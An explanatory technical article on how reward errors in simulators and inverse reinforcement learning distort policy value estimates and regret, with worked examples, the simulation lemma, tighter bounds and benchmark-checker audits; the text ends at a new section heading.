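# Reward errors in simulator-based and inverse reinforcement learning: bounds on the value of learned policies

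## What is a reward error, and what can it distort?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, learns how to act from a numerical reward. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect a high total. A reward error is a difference between the true reward R, which measures what the designers want, and the learned reward R̂, which training uses. Here, "learned reward" includes rewards that a programmer wrote into a simulator as well as those an algorithm inferred. A reward error can distort the estimate of how well the agent performs, and it can lead training to the wrong behaviour. An error that badly distorts the estimate can still leave the best behaviour with the highest total, although an error of a few hundredths is sometimes enough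 to change which behaviour comes out on top.

### Policies, values and occupancy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function (the "dynamics") that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

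The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

A subscript, as in J_R or J_R̂, shows which reward goes into the sum. An optimal policy has the highest value available. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Errors in the reward accumulate over the same horizon. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats 1/(1−γ) as roughly the number of steps that count, although at γ = 0.9 the steps after the tenth still carry 35% of the total weight.

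Value has a second form that is often easier to work with. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted occupancy of a policy as

d_π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1, and the value is their reward-weighted sum times the effective horizon:

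J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Some papers, including *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), omit the factor (1−γ), so that value is occupancy times reward. With or without this factor, occupancy depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. A wrong reward in a state that a policy never visits therefore doesn't change that policy's value, and a reward that is too high in one place can offset one that is too low in another.

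### Two routes

An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between route A and route B at the start and then stays on that route forever. The true reward R is 1.00 per step on route A and 0.95 on route B, so the routes are worth 10 and 9.5. The learned reward R̂ is 0.97 per step on A and 0.98 on B. The reward error ε_R, the largest absolute difference between R and R̂ over all states and actions, is therefore 0.03. Under R̂ the routes are worth 9.7 and 9.8, so an agent that maximises R̂ takes route B.

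These numbers do not depend on why the learned reward is wrong. Two causes are common in practice, and they produce different kinds of error.

### Simulators that score behaviour wrongly

Developers train and test many policies in simulation, because mistakes there do no harm. The simulator has to imitate both how the world responds to an action and how good the result is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, measure the reward error ε_R and the dynamics error ε_T separately. The dynamics error is the largest L1 distance between the true and simulated next-state distributions (the sum, over next states, of the absolute differences in probability). Theoretical papers also use "simulator" for an idealised oracle that returns samples from the true dynamics on request, as Chi and colleagues do. Such an oracle has no dynamics error.

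Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide the difference between simulated and real performance into observation, action, transition and reward gaps. Their example of a reward gap for language-model agents is a benchmark that rewards only accuracy, although real use also involves delays and tool fees. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the term "objective gap" for the same fault. In its example, a robot inserts a part to the right depth, but the part would not hold in a real fixture.

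*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three simulated benchmarks for robot manipulation. Each task has a success checker, a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state and returns success or failure. The audit found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty were false successes. For example, one checker passed a robot that had lifted a bottle 3 cm when the instruction was to shake it. The other 21 were false failures. In one, the checker failed a robot that had placed a stapler correctly on its mat but turned by 5°, though the instruction did not mention orientation. The checkers had passed their earlier validation because the scripted expert demonstrations never reached the states where the rule did not match the instruction.

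A gap between simulated and real success rates does not always come from a reward error, though. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a low-cost robot arm, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On one group of tasks, much of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. This is a dynamics error, so changing the success rule would not remove it.

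In language-model training, the success checker is a verifier, which compares a model's answer with a reference or runs its code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a verifier by the probability ρ⁺ that it rewards an incorrect response and the probability ρ⁻ that it rejects a correct one. The designers must also decide what the true reward is. If they care about valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive.

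### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

The other common source of error is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's observed behaviour. IRL is attractive because people can often do a task whose reward they could not write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole using camera images needs a non-trivial reward function.

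A demonstration contains actions but no rewards, so every IRL algorithm has to assume a demonstrator model, a rule for how the demonstrator's reward produces its behaviour. Three such models are standard.

The simplest is optimality: the demonstrator follows an optimal policy for its own reward. On the two routes, an optimal demonstrator always takes A.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, but makes a mistake less often the more value it loses. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The demonstrator picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The routes have Q* values of 10 and 9.5, so the demonstrator takes A about 62% of the time when β = 1 and over 99% of the time when β = 10.

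Maximum causal entropy also produces a noisy demonstrator, but it treats the noise as something the demonstrator is paid for. The demonstrator maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of its choice in that state, zero for a certain action and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin flip between two. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy, and there is exactly one for each reward. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), where

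Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α)]

The inner sum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This equation uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials where the ordinary equation for Q* uses a maximum.

The two noisy models can predict different behavior, even though both formulas turn action values into probabilities in the same way. They agree on the two routes because there is only one decision, so the soft-optimal policy equals the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/α. But suppose route B offered, at every later step, two actions with the same reward and the same result. These duplicate actions don't change the return available on B, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 still takes A over 99% of the time. A soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 0.1, however, collects an entropy bonus at each of those steps, which raises the soft value of B from 9.5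 to about 10.12, and it takes B about 78% of the time. An algorithm that assumed the wrong model would therefore interpret the same demonstrations quite differently.

The entropy bonus is reasonable because it roughly captures a preference for plans that survive random errors. Skalse and Abate compare a direct train with a slightly faster journey that involves several connections, and a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct train. The bonus also has a practical advantage, according to Gleave and Toyer. Every demonstration has some probability under the model, so a human's mistake does not rule out every reward. Doubling every reward together with the bonus's weight α leaves behaviour unchanged, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets α to 1 and measures all rewards on that scale. Inferred rewards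 therefore have no natural scale, and a figure such as ε_R = 0.03 means little for them until someone fixes one.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists a fourth assumption, that the demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a known amount, and stresses that different assumptions lead to different inferred rewards from the same behaviour. None of the standard three is accurate for people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence of detectable differences between human data and data generated from these models. A reward that is wrong about the demonstrator's goals can be acceptable to someone who only wants to copy a skill, but not to someone who wants to learn those goals. Even with a correct model, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Is Inverse Reinforcement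 Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) mentions the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

### Evaluation error, optimal values and regret

Whatever its source, a wrong reward affects three quantities that are easy to mix up. Here π* is the best policy under R, and π̂ is the best policy under R̂.

The evaluation error of a policy π, |J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)|, is the difference between its values under the learned and true rewards. It is 0.3 for either route. The difference between the optimal values, |J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π*)|, compares the best value attainable under each reward. These values are 9.8 and 10, so the difference is 0.2. Regret, J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂), is the true value lost by following the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. Route B is truly worth 9.5 and route A 10, so the regret is 0.5.

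Lobel and Parr make the same distinction between evaluation error and regret. Their main theorem concerns one policy in two decision processes. They separately consider how much worse a policy does in the real process after training in an approximate one, which is a comparison of two policies under the same reward. The table below shows why this distinction matters. The true reward stays at 1.00 for A and 0.95 for B, and only the learned reward changes.

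| Learned reward (A, B) | Evaluation error of A | Evaluation error of B | Difference between optimal values | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.03, 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.95, 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.00, 1.02 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.94, 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the learned rewards are 1.03 and 0.98, both evaluation errors are the same as in the original example, but the agent takes the right route and loses nothing. Errors that shift the values of all policies in the same way do not change which policy ranks highest.

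If the learned reward swaps the two rewards, to 0.95 and 1.00, the optimal value is 10 under both the true and learned rewards, but the agent takes the wrong route. Equal optimal values don't show that the learned policy is optimal under the true reward, because different policies may achieve them. The error does appear in the action values, since taking A is worth 10 under the true reward and 9.5 under the learned one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore bounds regret using the gap in optimal action values over every state and action.

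The last two rows show why an accurate score for a single policy is not enough. With learned rewards of 1.00 and 1.02, the truly best route has no evaluation error, but the agent doesn't choose it because the learned reward for route B is too high. With 0.94 and 0.95, the score is accurate for the route the agent takes, so checking the finished policy against reality would reveal no error. The agent would still be giving up 0.5, because the error is in the score of the route not taken. To address this, Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for planning with an estimated reward requires the estimated and true rewards to give similar values along some near-optimal policy, and the estimated reward never to exceed the true one. A learned reward of 1.02 for route B violates the second requirement.

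Real scoring errors can behave like the harmless error in the table. Suppose a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, with false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻. A model with true success rate p then gets a measured rate of ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, true rates of 60% and 50% are measured as 52% and 45%. The measured rates are wrong, but they keep the true order whenever ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is less than 1.

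The results were similar on the robot benchmarks, though the margin was narrower. Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers and rescored the same recorded episodes. Success rates changed by up to 9.1 percentage points, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the leader's margin over the runner-up shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. The errors also affected some policies more than others. In a task that asks the robot to click a bell, the original checker passed robots whose gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. After the repair, one policy kept all its successes on this task, another fell from 95% to 20%, and a third fell to zero. A faulty reward can do more harm in training than in choosing among finished policies, because a policy trained on the original checker would earn no extra reward for touching the bell.

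## How far off is a simulator's estimate of a policy's value?

Song and colleagues could measure evaluation error directly by comparing against repaired checkers. A developer who lacks the true reward usually has only a rough idea of how wrong the simulator is at each step. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, but the effect of dynamics errors can grow with the square of the horizon, because one wrong transition can put the simulated agent in the wrong state for every later step.

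### A wrong reward with correct dynamics

If the dynamics are correct, a policy has the same occupancy under both rewards. Subtracting the occupancy formula for J_R from the one for J_R̂ gives an exact identity:

J_R̂(π) − J_R(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d_π(s, a) [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)]

The evaluation error is the absolute value of this quantity. It equals the average reward error along the policy's own path times the effective horizon. On route B the average error is 0.03 and the effective horizon is 10, so the estimate is 0.3 too high (9.8 instead of 9.5).

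Positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum. Suppose a policy flips a fair coin at the start and then follows route A or route B. Half its occupancy has an error of −0.03 and the other half +0.03, so both rewards give the policy a value of 9.75. A developer who tested only this policy would not detect that the reward is wrong everywhere.

Random noise also cancels if a grader's mistakes average to zero for every state and action, because R̂ then equals R in expectation and more test runs average out the noise. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy in the direction of higher reward. Independent zero-mean noise leaves the average direction of the update correct and adds variance that shrinks as the number of runs grows. More runs do not remove a systematic bias, which generally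 changes the average direction.

Usually nobody knows the error at every state and action, only a limit on its size. Replacing each difference with the largest one gives

|J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ)

The evaluation error equals this bound when the reward error has the same sign and the full size ε_R in every state the policy visits. This happens on both routes, since 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, so no smaller bound can hold if ε_R is all that is known. The bound can also be much larger than the actual evaluation error. Suppose the learned reward is off by 1 in a state that accounts for 0.1% of a policy's discounted time, and is correct elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the evaluation error is 0.01, but the bound is 10.

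The same argument works for other ways of adding up rewards, because only the total weight on the steps changes. Over H steps without discounting, the weights add up to H and the bound is Hε_R. For the long-run average reward per step, the weights add up to 1 and the bound is ε_R. A reward error of 0.03 can therefore change the total over 100 undiscounted steps by up to 3, or the long-run average by up to 0.03. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of these bounds is the same fraction ε_R of the largest possible value, whatever the horizon.

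### Average error on data and the coverage ratio

The largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure. What developers normally have is a test set on which they can compare the learned reward with trusted labels, and this gives an average error. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data at each state and action, and let ε̄ = Σ μ(s, a) |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| be the average error. The coverage ratio κ is the largest value of d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a), the greatest factor by which the policy visits a state and action more often than the data do. Since d_π is never more than κμ, the identity gives

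|J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ κ ε̄/(1−γ)

Suppose the learned rewards are 1.00 on route A, which is correct, and 1.02 on route B, which is 0.07 too high. If 95% of the test data come from A, the average error is 0.0035. Multiplying this by the effective horizon of 10 gives an estimated evaluation error of 0.035. But a policy that always takes B has a coverage ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, so its bound is 20 × 0.035 = 0.7, which equals its actual evaluation error.

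Test reports often give the mean squared error instead. The corresponding bound, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is √(κ × mean squared error)/(1−γ), which is also 0.7 here.

If the data contain nothing from route B, the ratio is infinite for a policy that goes there, and the bound places no limit on the error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use the same technique for errors in the dynamics and call the coverage constant the critical bottleneck of their guarantees. (Their occupancy sums to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1, so their κ already includes the effective horizon.) They argue that poor coverage is a particular danger after training because a strong optimiser finds and exploits small inaccuracies in a simulator. A test set gathered under an earlier policy may contain few of the states that the new policy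 visits.

### Wrong dynamics and the simulation lemma

The dynamics may be wrong because the simulator's physics are wrong or, in inverse reinforcement learning, because the demonstrator and the learner face different dynamics. Either way, the policy's occupancy changes too. Write J(π) for the true value, Ĵ(π) for the value with the simulator's reward and dynamics, and d̂_π for the occupancy in the simulator. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

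Ĵ(π) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × [Σ d_π (R̂ − R) + Σ (d̂_π − d_π) R̂]

The first sum is the reward error along the real path, as before. The second arises because the simulated agent visits the wrong states and collects the learned reward there. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, make a similar division for simulators that businesses fit to historical data, separating errors in the response (the average outcome of an action in a given state) from errors in the transitions between states.

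To bound the displacement, one needs to know how ε_T builds up over time. The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. For rewards between 0 and 1, its usual modern form is

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

Kearns and Singh limited the error in each transition probability separately. Lobel and Parr note that later work instead limited the L1 distance between whole next-state distributions.

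The proof compares one step at a time. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The difference between the true and simulated values of a state therefore has three sources:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- The next-state probabilities differ. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so none is more than 1/(2(1−γ)) from the midpoint of that range. Shifting all values by the same amount has no effect on this difference, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The contribution is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)).
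- The values of the next states differ too, which contributes at most γ times the largest difference anywhere.

If D is the largest difference over all states, then D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, a simulator with ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02 looks fairly accurate. The reward term is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the dynamics term is 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.0001) = 99. The bound is therefore 100, which is uninformative because all values lie between 0 and 100.

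### A tight bound

The problem comes partly from the lemma and partly from the simulator. With ε_T = 0.02, the simulator misplaces up to 1% of the next-state probability at each step. The old proof adds another 1% at every step, as if no probability had already been misplaced. Its total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200 steps, though at most 100% can be misplaced.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. If the same policy runs in the real and simulated processes from the same starting state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the previous step's overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. In the example, the overlap is still at least 37% after 100 steps.

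Within the overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Outside it, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one process and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2))

In the example, this is 100 − 0.99/0.0199, or about 50. The table shows both bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01 as the dynamics error grows. The largest possible error is 100.

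| Dynamics error ε_T | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 20.6 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 496 | 83.4 |

The bounds agree closely when ε_T is much smaller than 1−γ. Lobel and Parr show that the old lemma is the first-order approximation of the new bound around zero error, so no bound of that linear form can be tighter for very small errors. Na and Lee (2026) still use the linear form in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, with the dynamics term scaled by the largest reward.

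A two-state example shows that the new bound cannot be improved. In the real process, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, so the value is 100. In the simulator, that state has reward 0.99, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of moving permanently to a second state with reward 0. The L1 distance is 0.02, since one next-state probability is 0.01 too low and another is 0.01 too high. The simulated value, 0.99/0.0199 or about 49.7, differs from the true value by exactly the bound. Here the dynamics error acts like extra discounting, reducing the effective horizon from 100 to about 50.

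In the same example, a reward error alone would shift the estimate by 1 and a dynamics error alone by 49.7. Together they shift it by 50.3, slightly less than the sum, because a reward error matters only while the simulated agent is still in the right state. So a modest error per step can halve a long-horizon estimate, and no proof can rule this out without more information about the simulator. These results hold for a fixed policy. If the policy is optimised in the simulator, the corresponding bound on lost value is twice as large.

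The bounds behave in much the same way over a fixed horizon. For H undiscounted steps, the old bound is Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_T/4, and the tight one is H − (1−ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1−ε_T/2)ᴴ). With the same errors and H = 100, they are 50.5 and 37.2. *Ask to Learn* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with queries to a simulator, gives a guarantee with a similar dependence on the horizon. The guarantee includes an additive penalty for an imperfect simulator, with leading term H(H+1)η, where η is an upper bound on the misspecification. The penalty vanishes as η goes to zero.

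For long-run average reward, ε_T alone gives no useful bound on the error. In the two-state example without discounting, the simulated agent eventually moves to the state with reward 0 and stays there. Its long-run average is therefore 0, however small the chance of moving at each step, while the true average is 1. An error in the reward alone could change the average by at most ε_R.

Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal need another condition, because their length isn't fixed in advance. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) gives a simulation lemma for such tasks, in which the agent tries to reach the goal at the lowest total cost. Each step must have at least some positive minimum cost. The error scales inversely with that minimum, because a policy with a given total cost can take more steps when each step has a lower cost, so small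 errors have longer to accumulate.

### When the simulated state is only slightly wrong

L1 distance treats a small prediction error the same as a large one when the true and predicted distributions don't overlap. If a robot's hand moves to 30.0 cm and the simulator puts it at 30.1 cm, there is no overlap, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. The tight bound then allows everything after the first step to be wrong. This is far too pessimistic for most robots, because a hand that is 1 mm off will usually earn almost the same reward.

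Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure dynamics error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They also assume that the functions involved are Lipschitz, meaning their outputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. The smallest such multiple is the Lipschitz constant. For their value bound, they assume the true reward is known. The bound is tight when the dynamics are deterministic and linear and the reward is linear.

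Timor and colleagues extend the result to a learned reward. Their setting is "training in imagination", in which a policy practises entirely inside a learned simulator that supplies both next states and rewards. Let δ be the largest distance between the true and predicted next state, and let L_r, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the true reward, the true dynamics and the policy. For deterministic dynamics,

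|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)δ/((1−γ)(1−γL)), where L = L_f(1+L_π)

The reward term is the familiar one. The other term comes from comparing real and simulated runs that start in the same state. After one step they are at most δ apart. At each later step, the existing gap is multiplied by at most L, which accounts for both the different states and the different actions the policy takes in them, and the simulator adds up to δ of new error. The gap after t steps is therefore at most δ(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). It changes the true reward by at most L_r(1+L_π) times the size of the gap, and summing these changes over time with discounting gives the formula.

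The sum is finite only if γL is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and a policy that always takes the same action (so L_π = 0), the dynamics term is about 32δ if L_f is 0.8 and 90δ if L_f is 1. If L_f is 1.12, the theorem no longer applies. With γ = 0.99, L has to be below about 1.01, so the system and policy together can hardly magnify small differences. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where γL is at least 1. That case is important because small differences grow quickly in some systems, such as a robot balancing on one leg.

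They also tested how close actual errors come to the bound by building 525 configurations, each with a process, a policy and a perturbed simulator, and dividing the evaluation error by the bound for each one. Of these, 150 were synthetic systems that met the assumptions by construction, and 375 were linear systems with a quadratic reward, kept within a limited region.

| Configurations | Median ratio of actual error to bound | Maximum ratio |
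|---|---|---|
| 150 synthetic | 0.0035 | 0.9995 |
| 375 linear with quadratic reward | 0.034 | 0.999 |
| All 525 | 0.015 | 0.9995 |

The bound held every time, as a correct theorem must, but in the median configuration it was about 65 times the actual error. The actual error reaches the bound only if the errors are as large as possible at every step, all push the value in the same direction, and grow at the fastest rate the Lipschitz constants allow. Some configurations came within 0.1% of the bound, so dividing it by 65 would not give a guarantee. In about two thirds of the synthetic configurations, the ratio of actual error to bound was below 0.01, and almost none had a ratio between 0.01 and 0.5, so a typical ratio would have been a poor guide even within that group. The test used only deterministic dynamics, and another collection of systems could have a very different median.

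### Splitting a budget between dynamics and reward data

Because the bound has separate terms for reward and dynamics, it can suggest which kind of data to buy. Reward data are often more expensive, since they may need a person's judgement, whereas transitions can come from simply running the system. Timor and colleagues assume that both errors fall as powers of the number of samples: δ in proportion to N_dyn^(−α) and ε_R in proportion to N_rew^(−β). Minimising the bound for a fixed budget then gives a simple rule:

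(spending on dynamics data)/(spending on reward data) = (α × dynamics term)/(β × reward term)

If the exponents are equal and the bound's dynamics term is three times its reward term at the best allocation, three quarters of the money should go to dynamics data. A longer horizon or a system that magnifies differences increases the effect of dynamics errors, so more of the budget should go to dynamics data.

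In one synthetic control task, the fitted exponents were 0.96 for the reward and 0.11 for the dynamics, so ten times as much data reduced the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by about 22%. Timor and colleagues think this difference is plausible because a reward is one number and a next state consists of many, but they note that the exact values depend on the task and the networks. In their linear systems, both exponents were close to 1. The experiment measured mean squared errors, while the bound uses the largest errors.

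The rule worked much better with measured sensitivities than with Lipschitz constants. On 18 nonlinear test cases, Timor and colleagues measured how much the policy's value changed when they perturbed the dynamics or the reward. With those measurements, the rule typically recommended a ratio of dynamics to reward samples within about 6% of the best one. With worst-case Lipschitz constants, on 30 linear systems, the recommended ratio was typically almost 2,000 times too high, so a developer who followed it would have collected hardly any reward data. The measurements require evaluating the policy in many perturbed simulators, which may be impractical for a large system.

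### Rewards in states that never occur

So far, we have assumed that the true reward R is defined in every state the simulated agent reaches. This may not hold when the dynamics are wrong, because a flawed simulator can produce states that could never occur in reality, and R need not be defined there. The derivation of the Lipschitz bound relies on this assumption because it uses the true reward in the simulated state.

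*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem with a simple video game called Shooter. A ship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for a bullseye. The explosion shows how many points the player gained. The learned simulator predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one. In one version the patch is too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet beneath it, so when a bullet hits, the simulator draws a malformed explosion.

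Data from the real game cannot determine how much reward that image should earn, because the image never appears there. A reward function could assign any number to it and still be perfect on every state the game can reach. The obvious hand-written rule gives points only for a properly drawn explosion, so it would give the malformed one nothing. In simulation, the agent would then lose a point for shooting and earn none. The useful reward is 20 if the image stands for a bullseye, but whether it does depends on this particular simulator's mistakes, not on the game.

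Like the overlap argument, the usual bounds count reward error only in real states and assume that the reward in every wrongly predicted state is wrong by the maximum amount. These bounds remain valid, but they assume this maximum error even when a simulator draws an odd explosion and still awards the correct 20 points.

Talvitie's alternative is to run the simulator and the real environment side by side with the same actions, and compare the rewards at each step. If s_t is the real state after t steps and z_t is the simulated one, the "hallucinated reward error" is

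Σ γᵗ E |R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

This sum bounds the evaluation error without a separate term for the dynamics. The estimate can be accurate even if every simulated state is wrong, as long as the simulator produces the right rewards in the right order. Talvitie proves that the sum is never larger than the corresponding bound with separate reward and dynamics terms. The proof requires a deterministic environment and a policy whose actions don't depend on the state, such as one that acts at random. Many planners use such a policy, since they estimate the value of an action by following it with random ones.

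Talvitie used the same comparison to train the reward model, labelling each simulated state with the reward that the real game gave at the same step. The experiments, averaged over 50 trials, compared this model with one trained only on real states and with the hand-written "perfect" rule. In the version with malformed explosions, planning failed with the perfect rule and did poorly with the reward model trained on real states. Planning with the reward model trained on simulated states, and a dynamics model also trained on its own simulated states, did about as well as planning with a perfect simulator.

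Learned rewards beat the perfect rule even when the patches were large enough for perfect predictions. The simulator still made some errors during learning, and the learned rewards happened to generalise better to the slightly wrong images.

A reward of this kind fits only the simulator it was trained on, so the reward model might need retraining if a developer corrected the explosions. The method also needs a real environment that can restart from chosen states and run in parallel with the simulator, which is easy to arrange for a video game but hard for most physical systems. Still, the experiment is a warning about ε_R, because it shows that a reward can have no error in any real state and be useless in the simulator where the policy trains.

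### Making the simulator accurate where it matters

A developer can also try to reduce the error in the dynamics, but ordinary training may focus on details that don't affect the reward, because simulators usually learn to predict everything they record. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this reverses a choice. Each of two options produces one bit that records success and ten bits that don't matter. The options succeed 80% and 30% of the time, while their irrelevant bits equal 1 with probability 10% and 90%. The model is too simple to treat the bits differently, so it fits one rate to all eleven bits for each option. The best fit is 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse one. The simulator therefore always ranks the worse option higher, even though the rule for reading the reward from the success bit is exactly right.

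They apply this to software agents that write machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. If a model simulates a run in H stages and the only reward is a score between 0 and 1 at the end, the error in the predicted score is at most min{1, Hε_sim} + ε_eval. The term ε_sim is the largest error in any stage, measured as half the L1 distance, and ε_eval is the largest error in scoring the final state. The bound grows with H rather than H² because there is only one reward. Lee and colleagues avoid the first term by training a model to predict which of two programs will score higher without simulating either run. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Those language models weren't trained on this task, so the gap doesn't show how much of the gain came from skipping the simulation.

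Dann and colleagues train the simulator to make the evaluation error small for every policy of interest. They find the policies with the largest errors by setting up a second reinforcement learning problem in the real environment, where the reward for each action is the simulator's one-step prediction error. The best policy for this problem goes where the simulator is most wrong. Its total reward, multiplied by γ and a Lipschitz constant for the value function, is an upper bound on the evaluation error of every policy. The method then gathers data where that policy goes, retrains the simulator and repeats.

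When only the reward is wrong and the dynamics are correct, the occupancy identity makes this idea exact. A policy's evaluation error is the magnitude of its value under the reward R̂ − R. The policy with the largest evaluation error is therefore optimal for either R̂ − R or R − R̂, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for it if trusted rewards are available for comparison.

Dann and colleagues tested the method on five control tasks with between 3 and 23 state dimensions. The initial data contained few examples of sensitive events, such as a foot hitting the ground or a joint reaching its limit. Compared with standard training, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The comparison favours the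 new method, which could collect new samples, whereas the standard simulator learned only from the biased initial data.

In a second, fairer test, both methods collected data from a million steps in the real environment, and a new policy then trained only in the finished simulator. Policies came close to the best real performance on all four tasks with the new method, but failed on three with a baseline that collected data while maximising reward.

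Parikh and colleagues use a shop to illustrate another weakness of collecting data only under the current policy. If the shop sells out of its usual order, its sales data don't reveal whether a larger order would also have sold out. A simulator that keeps learning from these data can become very accurate about the current ordering policy but remain wrong about every alternative. The coverage ratio is infinite for a policy that places larger orders.

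Without further assumptions about demand, the only remedy in such a case is to try other orders, for example at random in a few shops for a limited time. Parikh and colleagues compared strategies in a simulated fleet of vending machines whose demand changed after the simulator was fitted. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at many machines, strategies that included experiments did best in most scenarios.

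## How much is lost by optimising the wrong reward?

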